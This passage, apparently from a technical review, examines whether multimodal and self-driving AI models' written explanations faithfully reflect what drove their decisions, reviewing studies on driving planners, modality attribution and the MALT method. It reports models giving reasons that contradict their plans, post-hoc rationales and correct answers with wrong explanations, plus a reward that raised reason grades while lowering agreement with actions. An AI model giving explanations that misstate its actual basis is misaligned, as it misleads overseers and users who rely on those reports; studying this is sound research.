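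Past motion is an effective shortcut because the training data are recordings of human drivers. Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and two seconds later the car has slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second. A model predicting the driver's path from that moment can do well by continuing the slowdown. It can also learn to write "slowing for the pedestrian" from the images. That sentence correctly explains what the human driver did, but it is false as an explanation of the model's plan if the model would have planned the same path with an empty road in the images.

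NVIDIA's labelling method should make this shortcut less useful. When the driver was reacting to something on the road, annotators attached the reason to a moment about half a second before the driver responded, when the car's past motion did not yet show the manoeuvre.

### Planning as well without images

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested for this shortcut by training models with different information removed. Their training set, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from real driving logs and covers 61 scenario types. Each sample contains camera images, a text description of the car's current state, past positions and route, a written chain of thought, and the path the human driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after seeing that path, with instructions to sound as if it were predicting, so the models learned from post-hoc explanations.

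The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes its reasoning and then its path as text. The table gives planning scores over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the plan with the recorded drive. In the closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan among traffic that doesn't react to the car.

| Information the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
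| Images, current state, past positions, route, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Current state, past positions and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, current state, route, written reasoning | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images, route, written reasoning | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

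Leaving out the written reasoning made almost no difference, so the reasoning did not improve the average plan. Leaving out the images too made no difference either. A model that received no images of pedestrians or traffic lights planned as well as one that received them and explained how they mattered. But as with mirages, this doesn't show that the model in the first row ignored its images, because each row is a separately trained model.

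The large losses came from removing the car's state and past positions. Song and colleagues treat this as further evidence of a disconnect between reasoning and planning, but any planner would do worse without that information. A model can reason correctly that the car should keep going straight, but without the speed it may still be unable to predict where the car will be in three seconds. The losses show that the motion data were hard to replace, which is compatible with the reasoning also having some influence.

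Changing the inputs of a single trained model gives more direct evidence. Song and colleagues replaced the images given to the model in the first row with a contradictory scene, and its open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.36. They then restored the images and replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, which gave a score of 92.39. If the model had followed the new decisions, many of its plans should have become much worse. The images or the reasoning could still have mattered in a few scenes without changing the average score much.

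In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every sample they inspected, the planned path reversed direction, but the reasoning still supported the original turn. The stated reason contradicts the path, so it can't explain why the model chose that path.

They also added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's actual speed. At 10 metres per second, this would move the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. The end of the model's path moved about 2.2 times as far as the false speed implied. For GPT-4o, which had no driving-specific training, it moved about 1.35 times as far. Both models overreacted to the motion data, but this doesn't show that their reasoning had no effect, because a planner can depend on both motion data and reasoning.

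Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". Their attention measurements are weaker evidence for this than the edits. In the final layer, the path tokens gave 1.8% of their attention to the images, 27.0% to the motion and route text, and 19.4% to the reasoning. In the early and middle layers they measured, however, the reasoning received more attention than the motion and route text.

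The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve planning in the model that already wrote reasoning. They see this as a sign that the disconnect between reasoning and planning is fundamental to current training. However, the training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct output format, so a model could earn every reward without following its own reasoning.

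### Rewarding agreement between the reason and the path

*Alpamayo-R1* adds a reward for agreement. A program converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the written reason. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't match or the program can't interpret the reason. Another reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. NVIDIA tested these rewards on a version with 0.5 billion parameters:

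| Training | Grade of the reason | Agreement with the path | Average path error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for the reason's grade | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for the grade and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

In the second row, rewarding better reasons produced reasons that the grader rated higher but that matched the car's behaviour less often. Anyone who trains models to explain themselves well risks the same problem. The agreement reward corrected this and also made the paths more accurate.

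NVIDIA describes the agreement reward as a way to ensure that the model's actions faithfully follow its reasoning, but the reward doesn't show whether the reasoning influenced the action. The model could choose a manoeuvre first and then write a reason to fit it, or derive both from the same images or past motion, and still receive the full reward. The matching program also checks only the manoeuvre, not its stated cause, which is the part that matters for a modality report. If the car stops for a red light and the model writes that it stopped for a pedestrian, the agreement reward is still 1.

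NVIDIA also found that training on written reasons improved driving. On difficult scenes, the closest of six planned paths was off by an average of 0.87 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. Song and colleagues found no such benefit over three seconds, perhaps because past motion is a better guide to the next three seconds than to the next six. But even a benefit from training doesn't show that a particular sentence affected the planned path, because learning to write reasons may have trained the model to detect more of the scene.

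*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compares rewards, including one that more directly targets whether a model's path depends on its own reasoning. This reward tests for that dependence by substituting other reasoning during training.

### Editing the reason and removing its cause

To find out whether the reason affects the path, researchers have to change one and watch the other. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They changed a decision such as "nudge left due to the stopped truck" to "nudge right" and had the model plan again with the same images and motion data. Any rewording can disturb a model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

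effect of meaning = path shift after the edit − path shift after a paraphrase

If the edit moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, only 0.2 metres can be due to the change in meaning. Across the models and benchmarks, these effects were small compared with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. These planners therefore relied more on the images than on their own stated decisions, whereas Song and colleagues' model had hardly used either.

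Manalu and colleagues then took 425 cases in which a model's reason named a removable object, such as a vehicle, and erased the object from the camera images. They had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. A faithful model should drop the object from its reason and, if the object was the cause of the original path, change its path. Manalu and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

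Other results are more favourable to Alpamayo. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a benchmark in which models' reasoning was edited in a driving simulator. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affected its actions, but ORION's did not, possibly because ORION's planner works from a single planning token. The Alpamayo results may be compatible, since editing the reasoning could change whether the car brakes but still alter its path much less than blanking the cameras does.

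*Drive the Thoughts* also cites a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path deviated 5.3 times more when its stated reason changed than when it didn't. A changed reason could therefore be a useful warning that the path has deviated. The finding is weak evidence that the reason drives the path, because a disturbance that hides a pedestrian could change the reason and the path independently.

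It may also be hard to identify which object caused the model's action. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from 210 front-camera images and measured how far Alpamayo 1's planned path moved. The object with the largest effect was a car in 78 scenes, a person in 48, a traffic light in 41 and a tennis racket in one. When they repeated the runs with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. The planner starts from random noise, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance, and the model had only one still image from one camera. Still, if the most influential object changes between runs, a stated reason that names a single object may be right for some runs and wrong for others.

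A reason can also name something that is in view but irrelevant. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that drives through a junction because the light is green. A pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a van parked on the shoulder doesn't matter at all. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about such causes correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that did better on these questions did not plan better paths when the scene changed, though the small number of models makes this a weak test of correlation.

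### Driving answers when the evidence is altered or missing

Questions about driving scenes are easier to test than paths because they have definite answers. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open-weight VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. With the images, the models correctly answered 60.1 to 78.3% of the questions about bad weather and 63.7 to 80.2% of those about junctions. When given a blank image instead, they often still gave confident driving advice, but sometimes declined to answer.

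Part of the models' accuracy with images came from a bias toward "yes" or "no". On the weather questions, Moondream 2B was right 76.0% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 46.5% when it was "no". SmolVLM 2.2B showed the opposite pattern, at 43.8% and 85.8%. All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest this is because "yes" is usually correct at night for questions such as whether to turn on the headlights.

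Gangisetty and colleagues also edited clear scenes to add fog, rain or snow. The models changed their answers in 13.4 to 39.3% of cases, with a mean of 29.2%. They call this limited sensitivity, but it is unclear how often the answers should have changed, since fog should change an answer about headlights but may not change one about a traffic light. PaliGemma 3B changed its answers most often and was less accurate overall than three of the other models.

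Rewording the questions separated the models more clearly. On the weather questions, they gave consistent answers to between 78.5 and 87.1% of paraphrases. When the researchers negated a question, accuracy was between 36.6 and 52.2% for five models and 73.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A model that answers "yes" both to "should the driver stop?" and to its negation can't be basing both answers on the road. Gangisetty and colleagues asked four of the models to explain a selection of failures, and the explanations often relied on general safety rules or cited hazards that weren't in the image, such as a wet road.

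Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether models abstain when they lack the evidence for an answer. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions, each with a strong set of images that contains everything needed to answer and a weak set that lacks something essential but may still show the relevant object. If the question is whether another car is moving, for example, the weak set might show the car but leave out the earlier frames. The model should answer when given the strong set and abstain when given the weak one. It also has to draw boxes around the evidence.

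The main test used 2,830 of the questions. Results for five models without extra training, in percent, were:

| Model | Correct with strong evidence | Abstained with weak evidence | Did both | All boxes correct | Met every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 69.47 | 44.35 | 43.18 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 49.26 | 17.42 | 47.42 | 7.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 44.06 | 13.71 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
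| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 41.02 | 14.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 29.33 | 8.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best model answered 67.31% of questions correctly with strong evidence, but met every criterion on only 21.55%. If its boxes and its answering behaviour were unrelated, it would have met every criterion on about 19% (0.4435 × 0.4318). For Qwen3-VL-8B, the same calculation gives 8.3%, slightly more than it achieved. Locating the evidence apparently did little to help these models decide whether to answer. The last three models' boxes were almost never right, although they could usually tell whether the evidence was present, so they may have been unable to produce usable coordinates.

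Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about motion are the clearest example. When the evidence was strong, it answered 83.23% of these questions correctly, and it drew every box correctly on 52.21%. But it both answered correctly and abstained when it should have on only 1.08%. A correct answer and a box around the right car would not have shown a reader that the model would also have answered without the frames that showed movement.

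Training raised the share of questions on which Gemma met every criterion to 63.29%, and Qwen's share to 62.83%. When Gemma learned only when to answer and when to abstain, it did both correctly on 81.20% of questions but drew all the boxes correctly on only 49.58%, so it needed separate training to locate the evidence. After training, it abstained on more than 99% of the weak sets. This may be partly because it learned to recognise how weak sets look, for example that they have fewer frames, as happened with blank images in Ahmed and colleagues' training.

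### Naming the camera that supports an answer

In a car with several cameras, a modality report can simply name the camera that supplied the evidence. Wang and colleagues tested this on 122 questions, where always naming the front camera would score about 72%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did only a little better, at 77.5% and 74.1%, and Claude did best at 82.6%. When the evidence was in a side camera, all three were right only 46 to 58% of the time. Four of the six models never identified any of the few questions that no camera could answer.

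Wang and colleagues also had the models name a camera and then answer in one response. Claude got both right on 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.4 on 66.9%. When they received only the correct image, they answered 89.3% and 86.9% correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that finding the right camera is a major bottleneck. But multiplying each model's score for naming the camera by its score with the correct image gives 73.8% and 67.3%, within one percentage point of the joint results. We would expect this if choosing a camera and answering were largely separate tasks for these models.

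*GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition whose main measure is the same kind of joint score. The score rewards finding the evidence, but a model can name the right camera even when it could have answered using only the other cameras. GPT-5.6 Terra did this in Javadov and colleagues' driving test. It can happen even when a model has to name the camera before answering.

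### Lidar and radar

Many self-driving cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Two studies examine how much these sensors contribute to detecting objects, in systems that don't write explanations. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) divides a detection system's output into contributions from camera, radar and lidar. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares what cameras and lidar detected across about 400,000 objects, and finds that a traffic cone was nearly six times as likely as a truck to be visible only to the camera.

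*ObsDriveBench* (2026) comes closer because it gives language models lidar and radar data as overhead views alongside the camera images. Adding both raised three models' average scores on spatial questions by 0.65 to 4.54 points, but the benchmark grades only the answers. None of these studies checks written claims about what the lidar or radar showed or how much it mattered. There seems to be no published test of how often such claims are true, for example when a driving model writes that its radar found a car hidden by fog.

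## Tracing words to video, audio and text inside the model

To truthfully write that its radar found a car, a driving model has to keep track of which input that information came from. Psychologists who study human memory call this ability source monitoring. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested whether these models have it.

### Keeping track of where a fact came from

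The researchers paired photos with captions that described something else, and asked each model what was in the image or what was in the caption. Another language model judged which of the two the answer matched. The score, selectivity, leaves out answers that matched neither:

selectivity = share of answers from the requested input − share from the other input

Selectivity is 1 if a model always describes the requested input and −1 if it always describes the wrong one. If 80 of 100 answers describe the requested input and 20 describe the other, selectivity is 0.6.

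Ten of the 11 open-weight models scored above zero, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were almost perfect. Many of the smaller models often mixed up the two inputs. Models that place special marker tokens around the image generally did better, but the models without markers were mostly older, so the markers may not be the reason.

To test the role of the markers, Hua and colleagues changed the prompts of three of the best models. One version deleted the image markers and the label "Caption:". Another swapped them, putting "Caption:" before the picture and the image markers around the text. If a model relied only on labels, its selectivity should be about zero after the deletion and negative after the swap. Selectivity fell in both versions but stayed positive, so the models must also recognise an image by the kind of data it is. This is easy because image and text tokens already differ so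 much when they enter the language model that a simple classifier separated them perfectly.

The averages combine two requests with very different results. The models still described the image reliably after either change, but when asked for the caption they did no better than chance, and InternVL3-14B did worse. After a swap, it's debatable whether this is a mistake, since the word "Caption:" now stands before the picture. The deletion is a fairer test, because a person would probably still recognise the stray sentence as the caption.

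Qwen2.5-VL-32B also hardly needed the labels when the researchers' question called the written input "text", but it relied on them heavily when the question called it a "caption" or a "document". Telling an image from text therefore seems to be the easy case for a modality report. Clear labels would matter much more when both inputs reach the model as text, as a wristband's pulse readings and its wearer's note can. Models can use such labels even when the words mean nothing. The Qwen and Gemma models retrieved the right input almost every time when the image was labelled "Dax" and the caption "Wug".

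Labels also change how a model represents the content next to them. Hua and colleagues ran the models with the labels in place and saved the hidden states of the image and caption tokens. They deleted the labels and put the saved states back. Selectivity for captions rose from about zero to about 0.6 in the Qwen and Gemma models, so the caption tokens carried some information about their source. The researchers could also reverse a model's attribution by adding trained vectors to the hidden states of the markers. Adding them in early and middle layers made Qwen2.5-VL-32B describe the wrong input nearly every time.

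The task specifies an input, and the model has to give its content. To report which modality it used, a model has to identify where a fact came from and whether that fact affected the decision. A model with perfect selectivity could still attribute an alarm to the pulse when the note triggered it.

### Mismatches that don't reach the answer

A model may also hold information about an input without using it in the answer. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for this in omnimodal models, which take video, audio and text together. They used 500 film clips lasting one to five minutes, with questions that mentioned either an accurate detail or a false one. In one clip a man wears a maroon polo shirt, but the misleading question describes the shirt as blue, then asks about the colour of a woman's dress. Another question about the same clip mentions a loud drumbeat when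 the music is actually a delicate string melody. The answer options always included one saying that the visual detail was incorrect and one saying that the audio detail was incorrect.

Seven of the eight open-weight models caught at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details. Four of them never caught a false audio detail. Trimming the clips to the relevant moment made little difference, so film length wasn't the main problem. Qwen3-Omni caught 72.8% of the false visual details and 23.6% of the false audio details, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94.0% and 48.6%. But these two also rejected many accurate questions, answering only 41 to 54% of them correctly, compared with 54 to 75% for the other seven.

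Nguyen and colleagues then trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a question contained a false detail. Like the probes for mirages, these could pick up the question's wording as well as any mismatch with the clip. A classifier given only the wording was right 73.4% of the time on visual details. After the researchers removed the features that wording could predict, the probes still reached 76.7 to 80.7% in seven of the models. (They set aside the eighth, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, in some comparisons because its probe was almost perfect by the second layer.) The activations therefore probably contained some information about the visual mismatch, though the margin over wording is small.

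The audio evidence is much weaker. Probes on the same seven models reached only 65.0 to 69.5% on audio details. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but the probes had twice as many accurate questions as misleading ones. If the figures are plain accuracy, a probe that always predicted "accurate" would score about 67%. The models may have had no usable information about the false sounds, which would mean they failed to perceive the mismatch rather than perceiving it and failing to act on it.

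The researchers also used a probe to correct the answers, raising the scores of the two rejection options when it detected a false detail. Accuracy, averaged equally over accurate and misleading questions, rose from 38.0% to 53.0%, although most models got worse on accurate questions. When that loss was limited to three percentage points, the gain was 9.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models encode the mismatch but don't act on it. This resembles the wearable-sensor study, in which most of a reading's effect on the hidden state didn't affect the answer letters. However, this probe could apparently also use clues from the wording, so the gain doesn't show that a model had noticed the wrong shirt.

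### Correct answers with wrong explanations

In another version of the test, the models said whether a question's description of the clip was true or false and explained why in a sentence or two. Half the descriptions were true. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded the explanations. The table gives results for five of the models in percent, with the last two columns averaged over visual and audio questions:

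| Model | Correct answers | Correct answer, wrong explanation | True descriptions accepted | False descriptions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 52.1 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.8 | 18.2 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 52.1 | 6.7 | 96.8 | 7.4 |
| OLA | 52.8 | 4.9 | 78.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 55.2 | 1.9 | 23.9 | 86.4 |

MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave a correct verdict with a wrong reason in 33.2% of all its answers, which is 64% of its correct answers. For Qwen3-Omni, about 3% of correct answers came with a wrong reason.

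Nguyen and colleagues take Qwen3-Omni's low figure as a sign that it used the evidence, but they call this support partial because the judge and the model that wrote the questions are from the same family. A more basic problem is that the judge graded whether an explanation was correct, not whether the model had relied on the evidence it mentioned.

Even the check for correctness was loose. The judge had the right verdict and, for false descriptions, the general type of error, but not the clip. An explanation could pass by saying that the description was inaccurate, without identifying the exact error. A model could therefore do well by rejecting nearly every description and writing that the scene doesn't match. Qwen3-Omni came close to this, rejecting 76% of the true descriptions. Video-SALMONN-2 accepted almost everything, and it too had few wrong explanations for correct answers. A low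 figure for wrong explanations can thus come from a habit of accepting or rejecting most descriptions and giving an explanation that fits. MiniCPM-o's high figure is more informative, because even a lenient judge failed most of its explanations.

Asking for an explanation also changed what some models decided. When Qwen2.5-Omni gave only a verdict, it accepted 95.4% of the true visual descriptions and rejected 5.8% of the false ones. When it also had to explain itself, it accepted 17.6% of the true ones and rejected 92.2% of the false ones. The report prompt in Javadov and colleagues' film task also changed answers, but the changes were much less one-sided. An explanation given on request therefore may not describe the decision the model would have made if it hadn't been asked to explain.

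### Sounds that a model only saw

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models hold information about sound. The study used 250 short clips with their original sound and 250 with the soundtrack of an unrelated clip. The main model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, described each clip's video and sound, and a judge compared its description of the sound with human-written captions. The model scored 60% on the original clips and 23% on the mismatched ones.

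In one mismatched clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack is of a baby and a child talking. When asked what it heard, the model described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct" and correctly mentioned a child speaking. The helicopter was in the video, so the answer is in one sense grounded in the input, but it wrongly attributes the helicopter to the audio.

Selvakumar and colleagues then looked for the missing sounds inside the model. They took the hidden state at each audio token and applied the model's final step to it early, which converts the state into the most likely word. The resulting words, some of them in Chinese, included "engine", "keyboard" and "drill". On mismatched clips, these words covered 61.4% of the real sounds, while the captions scored 23%. The gap was wider for MiniCPM-o 2.6, at 75.4% and 22.1%. The true gap is probably smaller, because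 captions lose marks for invented sounds, while the internal measure counts only how many real sounds turn up.

A blocking experiment supports the idea that video displaces sound. The researchers blocked attention from the generated words to the video tokens, nine layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking video in the last layers made Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of sound much better, with a relative recovery of about 50%. Blocking audio there made them much worse. Information about the sound was therefore available, but information from the video interfered with it.

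On clips with their original sound, blocking the audio made descriptions of that sound only about 10% worse. The picture can make up for missing audio because a model shown a running engine, for example, can usually infer its sound.

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the preference for video comes from training. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its vision-language base model and which received no audio. When Qwen2.5-Omni wrote about sounds, 85% of its tokens were among Qwen2.5-VL's top three choices. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen2.5-VL also received the text written so far. After "the sound of a heli", for example, it could predict the rest of the word with little help from the video. Half the clips also had matching sound, which a model could often guess from the picture.

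### How MALT divides a word's score

Blocking an input shows what happens without it. It doesn't show how much the input was contributing while everything was in place. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, try to measure that with a method called MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing). A logit is the score that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. MALT splits the logit of a word that the model has written into parts:

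1. The model writes a caption as usual. The researchers then run it again on the finished caption and record its internal values.
2. For a chosen word, they find the direction in the last hidden state that raises the word's score.
3. They trace this direction back through the layers, working out at each one which direction in the earlier state leads to it.
4. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier positions in the sequence. A position's contribution is the attention weight multiplied by how far the copied information pushes along the traced direction. It is negative if the information lowers the word's score.
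5. They add up the contributions over all layers and group the positions by source.

The result is the main equation:

ℓ = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E + ε

Here ℓ is the word's score, and the next four terms are the contributions from video, audio, the prompt and the text generated so far. C_K combines constant terms in the attention layers with the contribution of tokens before the first video or audio token. E is the direct effect of the token just before the word, and ε is rounding error, which averaged 0.11% of the score. MALT needs one extra run with nothing hidden, whereas Shapley shares need many runs with parts of the input hidden.

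Cascone and colleagues illustrate this with a clip of a man on screen and a baby crying out of view. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned both. Video contributed more than audio to the word "man", and the reverse was true for "baby". In a made-up example, "baby" could have a score of 20, with 2 from video, 6 from audio, 1 from the prompt, 3 from earlier text, 7 from C_K and 1 from E. Audio would then be the most important input but supply less than a third of the score.

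### What nine models drew on

Cascone and colleagues applied MALT to nine open-weight models and 300 videos, asking for a one-sentence caption of each scene and its sounds. One model could process only 249 of the videos. They separated words for a sound, such as "crying" or "siren", from words for its source, such as "baby" or "ambulance". The table shows how much of the words' total score came from video and audio, and how often audio contributed more than video to a sound word, all in percent:

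| Model | Video, source words | Video, sound words | Audio, source words | Audio, sound words | Sound words with more from audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41 | 26 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 33 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 22 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 29 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| Ola-7B | 22 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 27 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 37 |
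| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every model, audio contributed a larger share to sound words than to source words, and video contributed a smaller share. Video still contributed more than audio overall, even to sound words. This may be partly because most of these models turn a clip into far more video tokens than audio tokens. Per token, audio contributed more than video in eight of the nine models.

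A component can make up a large share of a word's score without affecting which word the model picks, because it may raise the scores of all words equally. C_K alone made up 38 to 88% of the score in the six models whose attention layers have the relevant constant terms, and 13 to 22% in the other three. Cascone and colleagues therefore also compared each word with the runner-up to find which component favoured the chosen word most. Audio was not the most frequent result in any model. For sound words, it favoured the chosen word most 28% of the time in Ola-7B and 19% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. However, this comparison can miss the influence of a component that supports both words. If the runner-up to "crying" is "wailing", the sound can seem to have decided nothing, even though the model would have written neither word without it.

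Clips with swapped soundtracks give a clearer result. The researchers swapped the soundtracks within 25 pairs of clips. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event present only in the audio, audio contributed 5.90 to the word's score on average and video contributed 0.00. For the event present only in the video, video contributed 8.32 and audio 0.19. Audio also outweighed video for audio-only events in the five other models that mentioned enough of them to measure, though in MiniCPM-o 4.5 video still contributed 10.40, compared with 16.94 for audio. This is good evidence for the method because the correct source of each event is known.

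MALT's result doesn't contradict Selvakumar and colleagues' finding that video dominates, because MALT can only score words that a model has written. The 4-billion-parameter video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned only the visible event in 39 of 50 captions, and never mentioned only the heard one. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned both events in 26 captions. An explanation like video-SALMONN's 39 captions would leave out the sound, so MALT would have no word about it to trace.

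MALT could in principle detect the false report of a helicopter. If a model writes that it hears a helicopter, but the score for "helicopter" comes from the video and not the audio, there is reason to doubt that the model detected one in the audio. Cascone and colleagues analysed captions, so they didn't test claims like this one.

### When one input makes up for another

To compare MALT with removal tests, the researchers replaced the audio with silence or the video with black frames. They kept the caption the same and recalculated each contribution. For source words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the average changes in the score were:

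| Component | Audio silenced | Video blacked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video | +0.69 | −7.02 |
| Audio | −0.66 | +3.17 |
| Earlier text | +0.12 | +1.36 |
| Prompt | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| C_K | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| Whole score | +0.06 | −3.30 |

Silencing the audio cut its contribution by 0.66, but video's contribution rose by about as much, so the score barely moved. A removal test would show that the sound made no difference, while MALT shows that it contributed until it was removed. Both results can be right, because a removal test measures whether the word depended on the sound and MALT measures how much the sound contributed. If a model would have written "baby" without the sound, its explanation "I used the sound of the baby" may still be true, but a claim that the word depended on the sound would be false.

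In all nine models, earlier text contributed more when either input was removed. The test partly caused this increase, because the fixed caption still contained words the model had chosen when it had both inputs.

If MALT's contributions are meaningful, they should roughly predict how the score changes when an input is removed. If video contributes positively, for example, removing it should lower the score. For video, the sign of the contribution matched the direction of the change for 88 to 94% of words in six models and 59 to 77% in the other three. For audio, agreement ranged from 43 to 91%. High agreement is limited evidence for MALT, because always predicting a fall can do as well. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, that prediction was right for 94% of words when the video was removed, compared with 93% for MALT.

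A harder test is whether MALT can identify which input, audio or video, lowers the score more when removed. Cascone and colleagues gave equal weight to words that depended more on audio and words that depended more on video, so always answering "video" would score 50%. MALT scored 76% on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, 74% on VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV and 48% on MiniCPM-o 4.5. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, it correctly identified 97% of the words that depended more on video but only 54% of those that depended more on audio. These results are useful evidence about a model's general tendencies, but they are not enough to establish which input a particular word depended on more.

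The failure on MiniCPM-o 4.5 may be due to the removal test. The test compared the raw scores of the model's words, but a word becomes more likely only if its score rises relative to other words' scores. Removing both inputs raised the median raw score from 106.75 to 129.38, when it should have fallen if a higher score meant more support. Silence may also be a strange input for the model, though replacing it with faint noise changed some of the effects without improving the agreement.

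### What a position can and cannot reveal

The parts in MALT's equation add up exactly, but other divisions would too. Some steps inside the model multiply two signals, and MALT splits the credit evenly between them. Under other rules for dividing the credit, the share assigned to earlier text for one set of sound words ranged from 5 to 28%. Video contributed more than audio under every rule, so that broad comparison is more reliable than any single percentage. An existing method, AttnLRP, agreed with the removal tests about as well as MALT did on three models, although it leaves most of the score unexplained.

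MALT also takes the attention weights as given. If the sight of a baby in the video makes the model attend to the crying in the audio, MALT attributes the information the model gets there to the audio and does not count the video's role in directing attention to it.

MALT's most serious limit for modality reports is that it credits the position from which the model reads information, not the input where the information originated. An audio token can pick up information from the video frames before it, much as the caption tokens in Hua and colleagues' experiment picked up information from their labels. Generated text causes the same problem. If a model writes "baby" because the audio contains crying, and then reads that word when it writes "crying", some of the credit for "crying" goes to the earlier text instead of the audio.

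This may not matter much in a one-sentence caption, but it matters more when a wristband model reasons for several paragraphs before deciding to call for help. The decision might depend almost entirely on that reasoning. MALT would then measure a large contribution from earlier text without showing whether the reasoning came from the pulse or the note. Tracing that contribution back through each earlier word would require another method, which Cascone and colleagues name as a next step.

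## Ways to make reports follow the evidence

MALT and the earlier tests check an explanation after the model has written it. Researchers have also tried to make explanations true from the start. The table compares four notable approaches on the four claims from the wristband alarm.

| Approach | What the input contained | That it influenced the decision | That it would have sufficed alone | What would happen if it changed |
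| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking each step against the input | Yes, for things the checker can detect | No | No | No |
| Rewarding explanations that match measured influence | No | More often, but not in every report | Untested | Untested |
| Supplying evidence about a sensor's reliability | Partly, by showing how far to trust a reading | No | No | No |
| Writing the report from reruns | Yes, copied from the recording | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the values tested |

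### Checking each step against the image

Li and colleagues check a model's reasoning while the model is writing it. A helper language model lists the objects that each step mentions. One network then estimates the probability that an object is in the image (c_p), and another tries to draw a box around it and gives a confidence score (c_g). The object's score combines the two:

c = 0.7 c_p + 0.3 c_g

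Scores above 0.6 count as 1, scores below 0.4 count as 0, and those in between stay as they are. A step's score is the average over its objects. If the step's score is too low, the model rewrites the step using the checkers' labels, boxes and counts.

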